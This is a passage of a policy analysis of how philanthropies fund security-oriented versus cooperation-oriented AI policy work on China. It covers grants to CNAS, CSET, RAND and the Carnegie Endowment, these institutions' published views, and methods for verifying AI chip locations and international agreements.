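In early 2026 the fund's AI money went elsewhere. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth $1.16 million, including some money from its donor community:

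- **FAR.AI, $500,000**, and **Apart Research, $200,000**, to test whether AI models manipulate people, as the European Union's AI Office prepares to enforce its rules.
- **The EvalEval Coalition, $63,000**, for a public dashboard that lets officials compare test results across models and companies.
- **The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $100,000**, for polling and press work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions.
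- **Future Matters, $301,600**, to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity.

None of these is clearly security-oriented or cooperation-oriented. The last grant supports coordination among nonprofits, some of them international, rather than between rival states. The stated reason for the evaluation grants is that regulators have gained powers over advanced AI but lack the means to use them. The fund hasn't necessarily given up on dialogue, because the post covers only frontier AI and the fund also pays for talks under its nuclear and biological work. Its mix of grants could also change quickly, since it had $7.46 million unspent in December 2025, more than four times what it gave away that year.

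### Carnegie Corporation of New York

Carnegie Corporation of New York is a grantmaking foundation. It helps fund the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank in Coefficient Giving's records, but the two are separate organizations.

Carnegie Corporation of New York has supported the Center for a New American Security's work on AI since September 2018, when it funded a two-year project to build a field of study on AI and international security. In September 2021 it funded unofficial (Track II) dialogues among experts from states with nuclear weapons. According to Carnegie's *Center for a New American Security*, the experts were to draft agreements on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and on preventing incidents between autonomous systems from escalating.

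Open Philanthropy's grant for the CNAS working group on military AI dates from the same month as Carnegie's and matches it in length, subject and the nationalities of the experts. The two funders were probably paying for the same talks, though neither entry mentions the other. If so, the project cost more than Open Philanthropy's records show.

In June 2022 Carnegie funded two other projects at CNAS. One was on ways to bring the United States and China back to economic negotiations, and the other was on quantum technology, including its role in Chinese programmes that combine civilian and military research. A year later Carnegie renewed its funding for the dialogues on military AI.

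The June 2024 grant funded both kinds of work. Over 24 months, CNAS was to expand its research on quantum technology, which included advising Americans on "measures to mitigate technological breakthroughs" by China. It was also to continue its talks with China and Russia on military AI, meeting Chinese experts to lower the risk of war. The talks included work on a shared glossary so that nuclear-armed states could discuss AI and strategic stability in the same terms.

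The award is an imperfect example of mixed AI funding. The passage on breakthroughs is about quantum technology, and only the talks are clearly about AI. "Mitigate" is also ambiguous, since CNAS might propose ways to slow Chinese research or to cope with its results. The pairing may also be partly administrative. The quantum work came from the 2022 grant, due to end in June 2024, and the talks came from the 2021 and 2023 grants, so Carnegie may simply have renewed both at once.

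Carnegie's stated reason for the whole award is that both projects will help American policymakers and experts understand and respond to new technologies. By that reasoning, talks with rivals are partly a way to inform Washington. A security-oriented funder could give the same reason.

The entries for these grants omit the amounts. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a tally drawn from tax filings, lists about $1.2 million in grants from Carnegie to CNAS in 2019–2024. That figure covers grants on all subjects, and it may be too low. The same tally lists only $3.5 million from Good Ventures, although Open Philanthropy awarded CNAS $5.1 million in July 2022 alone.

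More recent grants have published amounts and show a similar mix beyond CNAS. In September 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) approved $300,000 for the Atlantic Council to run a US–China dialogue on high technology and $400,000 for a German Marshall Fund dialogue on Taiwan. At the same meeting, it approved $500,000 for RAND to study how new technologies could strengthen conventional deterrence and $250,000 for the research organisation CNA to study how Russia is rebuilding its armed forces. The RAND project's activity is security-oriented, but its premise is that better conventional forces could take the place of more nuclear weapons.

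In December, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) added $350,000 for US–Russia talks on strategic stability and $400,000 for IST to teach nuclear policy experts about AI and AI experts about nuclear policy. It also gave $300,000 to the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre in London for public estimates of the Chinese nuclear programme. Assessing a rival's arsenal is typical security-oriented work, though the centre was built to support arms control.

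Across the two meetings, the three grants for dialogues with China or Russia total $1.05 million, as do the three for studies of deterrence and rival forces. The exact match is a coincidence, and both lists contain other grants on China, Russia and nuclear weapons that are hard to classify. Still, the split is much closer to even than Coefficient Giving's.

Carnegie's support for this work may not last. In March 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) was still funding work on rivalry in Asia, with $600,000 each for Carnegie China and a dialogue on security in Northeast Asia. By June it was announcing grants as the Andrew Carnegie Foundation (2026). Of the 13 international grants it approved that month, nine concern migrants, refugees or displacement, and none concerns China or AI policy. The CNAS grant was due to end that month, and none of the four board lists from September 2025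 to June 2026 includes a renewal. Still, the grants from one meeting are not enough to establish a change of direction.

### The study that led to Nunn–Lugar

The same foundation helped fund the best-known security study to lead to cooperation between rivals. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Weapons, materials or experts could have ended up with terrorists or hostile states. According to Open Philanthropy, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, which produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report by Ash Carter (later US Secretary of Defense) and others on controlling the nuclear arsenal of a disintegrating state.

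Shortly before the report came out, Carnegie's president arranged for its authors to brief two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. That year Nunn and Lugar introduced a bill Carter had helped draft. Under the resulting programme, the United States sent money and experts to help former Soviet states dismantle weapons and secure the rest. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites.

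The task force would look security-oriented on most of the tests used here, because it assessed a rival's nuclear arsenal and its audience was in the US Senate. The policy that followed was cooperative, but American politicians still praised it on security grounds. Joe Biden called it "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history". A donor could therefore fund a security study today in the hope that it leads to a similar cooperative policy, and the grant record would show only the study.

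The case has limits as a model. According to Carter and his co-author William Perry, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so the foundations may have only improved and sped up a plan that would have happened anyway. The collapse of the Soviet Union also gave its successor states reasons to accept American help, and China doesn't have those reasons. Open Philanthropy cites the programme only to show that technology governance can have a large effect, and says it isn't suggesting that the risks of AI resemble those of the Soviet arsenal.

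### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplies most of the money for the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. Longview Philanthropy advises donors on catastrophic risks and runs its own fund, and it lists that fund's 2024 grants. It also co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Founders Pledge, Carnegie Corporation of New York and the funder PAX sapiens. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names the members behind each project but doesn't give each member's share of the funding.

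Three other funders offer a comparison with the mixed portfolios. The Packard Foundation funds scientific dialogue on AI, and in July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a programme on technology and security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, has contributed to two rounds of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants.

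A dash in the table means the published entries contain no clear example. The amounts exclude matching pledges, which depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere.

| Funder | Security-oriented | Cooperation-oriented | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022–2026 | Foundation for American Innovation, $2,523,000; RAND, $1,000,000; IST, $400,000; research relevant to US export controls, $300,000; CSIS, $291,000 | Simon Institute, $1,288,000; Safe AI Forum and its dialogues, $1,080,000; scholarship on international governance, $16,000 | Mixed |
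| Longview Philanthropy, 2024–2026 | Part of $317,500 to CNAS; Council on Strategic Risks, $210,000 | Part of $190,000 to the Carnegie Endowment; Pacific Forum, $50,000 | Mixed, mostly nuclear |
| Hewlett Foundation, 2026 | Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, amount not given | – | Leans to security so far |
| Packard Foundation, 2025–2026 | – | Safe AI Forum's dialogues, $450,000 | Leans to cooperation |
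| Future of Life Institute, 2023–2024 | – | – | Hard to place |

On these figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given $4.5 million to security and $2.4 million to cooperation, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. More than half of the security total went to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington that also works on many issues other than China. Excluding that money, the fund has given slightly more to cooperation.

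The balance also depends on whether the Oxford China Policy Lab counts as security or cooperation. The lab has received $2.4 million through the fund, as much as the whole cooperation column, and every entry lists the money as general support. Counting it as cooperation makes the two sides nearly equal, while counting it as security raises the ratio of security to cooperation funding to 2.9 to 1.

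In 2024 Tallinn gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, for research and analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. That year he also gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The records don't include his reasons for funding both. The mix may not reflect one person's plan, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund runs several recommenders' separate valuations through an algorithm in its main rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

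A special round in 2024 also put $4.1 million, nearly as much as the security column's total, into hardware that could limit how AI chips work after they are sold. This hardware could help enforce either export controls or an international agreement.

Moskovitz's share of the fund's 2026 round included $785,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $1.25 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

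Longview funds both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work in security policy generally, but hardly does so in AI. Through the consortium, it helped pay CNAS to study how Russia might exploit a crisis in two theatres at once, and the Carnegie Endowment to work on a "positive strategic agenda" between China and the West. The Carnegie Corporation of New York announcement also lists PAX sapiens as a funder of both projects. According to its title, the CNAS project is meant to avert a path to nuclear use, so the two grants could share an aim despite their different recipients. The largest AI grant in Longview Philanthropy's 2024 list is $733,000 in emergency support for six European groups working on the EU's AI Act, which is neither security-oriented nor cooperation-oriented work.

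These portfolios overlap, so they are not independent evidence of a pattern. Coefficient Giving, Carnegie, Founders Pledge and Longview have all funded CNAS. IST has received money from Coefficient Giving for work on export controls, from Carnegie for its programme on AI and nuclear policy, from Founders Pledge to plan talks with China, and from Tallinn for general support. Tallinn also gave Longview $1.22 million in 2024. A donor that backs a few well-connected Washington institutions will probably end up with a mixed portfolio whether or not it intends to.

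### Funders that lean one way

There is too little evidence to classify the grantmaking of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as security-oriented, cooperation-oriented or both. He might be expected to favour security-oriented work because he chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which pressed Washington to stay ahead of China, but that role is not evidence of what his philanthropies fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records list the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation as the charity that received $389,000 for the science organisation Convergent Research in 2022. That grant was made to one of Schmidt's organisations, not by it, and had nothing to do with China.

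The Hewlett Foundation's new programme is a better-documented example of a funder leaning towards security. It plans to spend $100 million by 2031, and its first $10 million in exploratory grants went to organisations including the Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. Although one of the programme's three priorities is called "global governance", under it the foundation offers to help American states, allied governments and "other capable actors" write rules for new technologies, while supporting "vital American leadership". The announcement does not name a rival state or mention dialogue with one.

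Hewlett's president, Amber Miller, says the foundation regards technological progress and safety as "natural complements". That is a stated reason for combining two aims, but those aims differ from beating China and working with it. The programme could still come to include both, because the phrase "other capable actors" could include China, and Hoover has already used money from Founders Pledge to help brief officials on US–China talks.

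The Future of Life Institute contributed about $2.5 million to the two Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, and none of it went to a national-security think tank. Its largest grant there was $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It also gave $252,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab and $1 million to the round on chip hardware. These grants show no support for security-oriented work and no clear support for cooperation-oriented work, but they exclude anything the institute funds directly.

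Packard leans most clearly towards cooperation. It gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Its other support for international policy is broader. Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists $1.125 million in 2023 for the think tank as a whole and for its programmes on nuclear policy, democracy and conflict, and global institutions. A later $200,000 grant is for work on AI's effects on democracy, which has little to do with relations between rival states.

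Even the dialogues that Packard supports get most of their money from funders that back both kinds of work. The Safe AI Forum has received about $2.7 million from Packard, Open Philanthropy and the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund donors gave more than 80% of that, and both also fund research at RAND.

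## Do the funded institutions divide into two camps?

The published work of CNAS, CSET, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment only weakly supports the idea that each institution has a side, which counting grants by recipient assumes. CNAS authors lean towards keeping chips from China, and Carnegie authors towards talking to Beijing. But CNAS also holds talks with Chinese and Russian experts, and two Carnegie researchers who argued for dialogue in 2026 both rejected loosening chip controls in exchange for it. The remaining disagreements are narrower and concern how much technical knowledge to share, what Chinese AI regulation is for, and whether a faster race is more dangerous.

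### CNAS on chips and military AI

In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the new rule would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. The rule barred military-linked buyers, but Egan and Sanders thought the ban almost unenforceable, because a company in China could pass the chips on or let a military customer use them remotely. They suggested that the government require location verification for exported chips, which would catch some of the diversion. Above all, they advised keeping strong export controls, which they called the surest path to American leadership in AI.

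Open Philanthropy's general support for IAPS is hard to classify, but at least some of IAPS's work is security-oriented. IAPS and CNAS released *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, in which Grunewald and Fist catalogued evidence that smugglers were getting large numbers of advanced chips into China and set out ways to stop them.

Four months after the H200 analysis, CNAS published *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged Trump to reaffirm a 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and to let working-level experts settle what that means in practice. They also wanted the talks to cover conventional forces. For example, two autonomous ships might collide, or an AI system might launch a cyberattack on the wrong target, and neither side would know whether the other had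 meant it.

A hawk could accept most of Stokes and Remler's reasons for talking to China. They argued that talks let Washington send firm messages and can strengthen deterrence, and that if China walks out, it will look uncooperative and the United States will look responsible. They conceded that Beijing had a poor record of keeping agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They chose military AI as the topic because they saw few others on which the two countries' interests were so closely aligned.

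A month later the same Remler published a much harder-edged report. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security and made six recommendations:

- The Commerce Department should publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release.
- The government's cybersecurity agency should issue warnings about Chinese systems and set up a centre where American developers can share intelligence on threats.
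- Commerce should write security-testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models.
- The national laboratories should run a classified programme to test Chinese systems.
- The State Department should convene monthly meetings of close allies.
- Commerce should report on the Chinese AI industry twice a year.

Most of these proposals would help the government measure Chinese AI rather than hold it back. But Remler added that the threats required more aggressive tools, such as tighter export controls and investment restrictions, and presented his proposals as a complement to "actions to degrade the Chinese AI ecosystem". Coefficient Giving supported the report, so at least some of its money at CNAS has gone to clearly security-oriented work, though the grant entries are too vague to show this.

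Remler's two publications are compatible if talks are meant to prevent accidents between the two militaries and controls are meant to limit what China can build. He doesn't make that distinction himself, but it fits both texts.

Other CNAS authors have put both kinds of advice in a single report. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Stokes and three co-authors, recommends new ways to reduce risk and manage crises with China and Russia. It also recommends American investment in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities, partly on the ground that better defences would give rivals less reason to attack. Co-author Colin Kahl is a senior fellow at CISAC, which Open Philanthropy has also funded.

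CNAS also runs the unofficial talks on military AI that Carnegie Corporation of New York funds. In the 2023 round, American, European, Russian and Chinese experts met to develop steps states could take to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations.

### Cooperation among allies

The CNAS dialogue for Northeast Asia has a different purpose. Its participants come from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so when they discuss export controls they are cooperating with allies and partners rather than with a rival. Founders Pledge describes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as trying to navigate the competition between Washington and Beijing.

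Cooperation among allies can be far from a rapprochement with China. Remler, for example, proposes monthly meetings that would start with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. Within four months, the group would set up a common method for testing Chinese AI systems, a schedule for releasing the results, and a standing process for joint action against Chinese developers. An international network of technical agencies already compares testing methods, but Remler considers it inadequate, partly because some of its members hedge between the United States and China. He would dissolve the new group if it had no measurable results within a year.

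All the participants in the Northeast Asia dialogue would be members of that group, but the dialogue may have a different aim. Its experts also discuss biological risks and safety standards, and allies could agree on a common standard and then offer it to Beijing. But chip controls work poorly unless the countries that make the equipment join them, so restricting China also takes a good deal of international cooperation. Whether a dialogue is evidence of a cooperative funder therefore depends on who takes part and what they intend to do with the result.

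### The Carnegie Endowment on talks without a bargain

The Carnegie Endowment comes closest to a cooperative camp, yet its authors set strict conditions on cooperation. Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the 2024 Geneva meeting failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer thought a narrower conversation had since become possible because China was investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

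Singer wanted the two governments to compare ways of testing models, including "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the flaws. But he thought neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. He rejected any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures, and thought a broad détente in AI was neither realistic nor desirable.

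Two months later his colleague Matt Sheehan, whose research at Carnegie has been funded by Open Philanthropy, proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). He expects each country to keep advancing its AI and to reduce the dangers out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus, but talks would still help each side build safer systems and learn what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival takes no precautions.

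Sheehan would decide whether to share a technique by weighing its effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a method makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He opposes trading chips for safety because safety work is hard and never finished, and a government that does it half-heartedly as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only such a trade, he argues, the Americans should walk away. Both he and Singer argue against bargaining away the chip controls, but neither defends the controls on their merits in these essays.

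Carnegie also works directly with Chinese institutions. In 2021 it published a report with the Shanghai Institute for International Studies on the danger that cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear command systems. Jiang (2026) notes that a US–China Track II dialogue drew attention to the same danger, but its points did not appear in either country's policy.

CNAS and Carnegie authors disagree about Chinese AI regulation. China requires developers to register AI products offered to the public and pass a security assessment. CNAS's Remler concludes that this system "is not about safety in the Western sense" but is a means of political control. Carnegie's Sheehan agrees that the early rules protected China's controls on information and that many parts of the system run counter to American values. But he points out that regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content and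 restrict companion chatbots, and he thinks the United States could learn from their approach.

If Remler is right, Chinese officials who say they take AI safety seriously may mean something quite different by "safety", and talks on the subject have less of a shared basis. Coefficient Giving has supported both *Red Lines* and Sheehan's research, so its grantees contradict one another on a question that bears directly on whether such talks are worth funding.

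### RAND on talks and the race to AGI

RAND authors have been more cautious than Carnegie's about what to discuss with China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours contact between experts but suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters. For example, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to do so. Research on the inner workings of models has inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Even a pure safety measure can backfire. American officials once declined to give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

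The commentary argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, though it grants that Chinese researchers may well discover the same techniques on their own. It recommends safer subjects such as risk management and AI incident reporting. The United States might learn more than it teaches about incident reporting, since all three Chinese regulations then in force required some form of it.

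The commentary contains one of the better arguments for Track II dialogues, though it is addressed to American policymakers and doesn't discuss such dialogues as such. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear locks, while the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. RAND has a more direct link to unofficial talks through the space project that Founders Pledge has supported.

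RAND has also published conflicting views on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the central dispute is over speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and make conflict less likely. Miles Brundage sees the pace itself as the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. He calls for baseline standards and ways to verify compliance.

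Neither fits the hawk–cooperator contrast well. Kreps defends speed as a way to promote stability between rivals, which is a cooperator's goal, and her case depends on openness. The editors point out that competition may make states more secretive, in which case a faster race would be no more transparent than a slow one. In the same volume, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. If he is right, winning the race would bring less military advantage than many racers hope. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

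RAND commissioned these papers with Perry World House, so they show which views it was willing to publish, not what its staff believe. Publications by its own researchers are also hard to place in either camp. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mazarr also wrote *Speed Isn't Working as an AI Strategy* for Carnegie's blog.

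Another paper, which RAND summarised in its newsletter, argues that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid an unwanted war, and that the diplomatic groundwork should start now. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) combines the two aims, urging Washington to "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

The initiative that commissioned work from Kreps and Brundage paid for it with RAND's income and with gifts that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview, Jaan Tallinn and others made or recommended. So nearly all the funders with mixed portfolios helped pay for a project whose contributors disagree about whether racing is dangerous. The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes RAND's assurance that donors do not influence its findings.

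### Was CSET hawkish?

CSET published both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work within about a year of its launch. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, examined options for pragmatic engagement between rivals. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn argued for tighter controls on semiconductors in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly on the chip supply chain and called for controls to curb Chinese progress in AI. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, urged Congress in September 2020 to seek multilateral controls on the equipment that makes advanced chips.

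Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that the United States should control chip exports so that democracies would lead in the technology. He said in the same testimony that the country should look for chances to collaborate with competitors, including China, to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom. A hostile journalist found the combination paradoxical. Remler combined much the same positions five years later.

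People concerned with AI safety disagreed in an online debate about whether all this made CSET hawkish. One participant had skimmed two CSET testimonies to a congressional commission on China and found them vaguely favourable to an arms race, though neither clearly encouraged one. Another remembered CSET as having a reputation for opposing escalation, and said its early research had shown that Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed. This participant said CSET's researchers did that work partly because they thought inflated fears of China were making an arms race more likely.

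A critic replied that export controls were a central example of hawkishness because their main motive was to beat China in AI. The defender of CSET answered that controls set China back without necessarily speeding up the United States, and called their effect ambiguous.

Both sides spoke mainly from memory and impression, and their exchange doesn't establish what CSET's staff intended. The two descriptions are also compatible. Officials can learn from a study showing China's dependence on foreign chips and equipment both that they have less to fear and where a restriction would hurt. The participants disagreed partly about facts and partly about whether "hawkish" describes someone's estimate of the threat or the policy they recommend in response.

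CNAS authors have since used CSET's research in security-oriented arguments. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of the entities that had won multiple AI-related contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The CNAS analysis of the H200 rule cites this finding to argue that banning sales to military buyers won't keep chips from the armed forces. Remler likewise cites a 2025 CSET report on open models, which anyone can download, when he argues that widespread use of Chinese systems creates dependence on Beijing. These citations don't show what CSET itself would recommend.

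### Three ways to combine the two kinds of work

An institution may employ or publish people who disagree, a single author may favour both approaches, or a single programme may pursue both. If only the first occurred, hawks and cooperators could still form two camps within the same institutions. The other two cases are harder to reconcile with a division into camps.

| Institution | Different authors | One author | One programme |
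|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Yes: chip controls and nuclear risk | Yes: Remler | Yes: technology and national security |
| CSET | Yes: export controls and stability | Yes: Khan | Unclear |
| RAND | Yes: faster and slower races | Partly: Frelinger and Mueller | Yes: geopolitics of AGI |
| Carnegie Endowment | No | Partly: Singer and Sheehan | Unclear |

Most commonly, an institution's authors disagree with each other or divide the work between them, and three of the four institutions have clear examples of this. Clear examples of a single author who favours both security measures and cooperation are rarer, but they come from the two institutions with the strongest records on chip controls. Singer and Sheehan are only partial examples, because they advocate talks but say only that they would not give up the controls in return.

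CNAS's technology programme employs both Egan and Remler, and it describes its purpose as securing America's edge while managing risks to security and democratic values. RAND's initiative on AGI has since become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which describes its purpose as helping decision-makers prepare for the consequences of AGI. That description commits it to neither racing nor restraint. The June 2024 award from Carnegie Corporation of New York covered both quantum research and the talks on military AI, but it is weaker evidence against a division into two camps because it may have bundled two separate projects.

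This sample can't show how often each case occurs across the four institutions, because it was chosen to include work of both kinds. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* alone lists 25 publications, on subjects from the theft of AI models to the future of work. The sample is thinnest for CSET, whose clear recommendations here all date from 2019 to 2021. CNAS and Carnegie state that they take no institutional positions on policy, so even a complete count would reflect their authors' views rather than the institutions' own.

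Readers also can't tell from a publication how far its author tailored the argument to its audience. Stokes and Remler were writing for an administration that prizes strength, and they presented talks as a show of strength. They may believe that, or they may have wanted the talks for other reasons and chosen the argument most likely to succeed.

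## Why can verification research serve both aims?

Egan and Sanders of CNAS want exported chips to report their location so that the US government can catch smugglers. Miles Brundage, in RAND's volume on the AGI race, wants ways to check that rival developers follow common standards. Both need to know where advanced chips are, and an engineer could work on that problem for either. Much verification research is therefore hard to classify as security-oriented or cooperation-oriented until someone decides who will receive the results.

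### What a verifier needs to know

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without first testing it for dangerous abilities. To check compliance, a verifier would start by locating the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes finding all the chips at one point in time, either through declarations backed by inspections or through monitoring of the factories that make them. Security features in the chips, or cameras, would then be used to monitor them.

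The verifier also needs to know who is using the chips, because cloud companies rent out computing power. A location check would not reveal the remote use that the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule addresses.

The amount of computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed in use and the running time. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit. Another 25,000 undeclared chips working on the same model would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26, just over the limit, and an accurate record of the first 10,000 chips would not reveal the violation.

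Finally, the verifier has to know what the computation was for. The same chips could train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. Evidence of the model, data and code would show which, but those are what a developer most wants to keep secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce verification to two tasks: showing that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Their RAND working paper, which Brundage co-wrote, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. It distinguishes compliance from safety, since two states could both obey a limit on operations without much reducing the danger.

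### The means proposed

| Means | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be | Needs honest declarations or access to chip factories |
| Location check | Whether a registered chip is near its declared site | Misses unregistered chips and remote users |
| Security features in the chip | What code the chip ran | A rival may not trust the manufacturer |
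| Devices outside the chip | Whether data traffic and power use match the declared work | Much of the technology is unbuilt or untested |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present | Requires access and may expose other secrets |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Accomplices may stay loyal or lie well |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent "layers": features in the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. With the sensors, for example, a verifier would rerun part of a declared job on trusted chips to see whether the result matched, then use power readings to help show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing at the site.

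States could introduce the verification layers that rely on people fairly soon. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The paper has not yet gone through formal peer review, and its optimistic conclusion is based on finding a plausible answer to each known problem, which is a weaker test than building the devices.

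Research on treaties already borrows from research on national security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which argues for preparing before a crisis creates demand, cites *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report on managing national-security risks through features in the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites the same report, along with IAPS's work on location checks and a 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tim Fist co-wrote both *Secure, Governable Chips* and the report on chip smuggling that CNAS released with IAPS.

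### One signal as export enforcement

A verifier can check a chip's location by "pinging" it from a landmark server, whose position the verifier knows. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so the chip can be at most 150 km from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

A server in Singapore could check the location of a chip licensed for a data centre in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state, by timing the chip's reply to a message. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, or the network could be slow. The check can therefore prove that a chip is nearby but not that it has left. It also fails if someone copies the chip's key into another device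 near the server.

If the Johor chip stops responding, American officials can ask the owner to produce it. If it is missing, they can investigate the reseller and place the companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts what American exporters may sell them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, and six others, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

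Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which uses data from servers and the delay in their communications. On 30 November it made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

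The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that the Commerce Department needs such checks to keep up with smuggling. It cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

### What Congress is considering

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring exported AI chips to carry a location check. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the proposal (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

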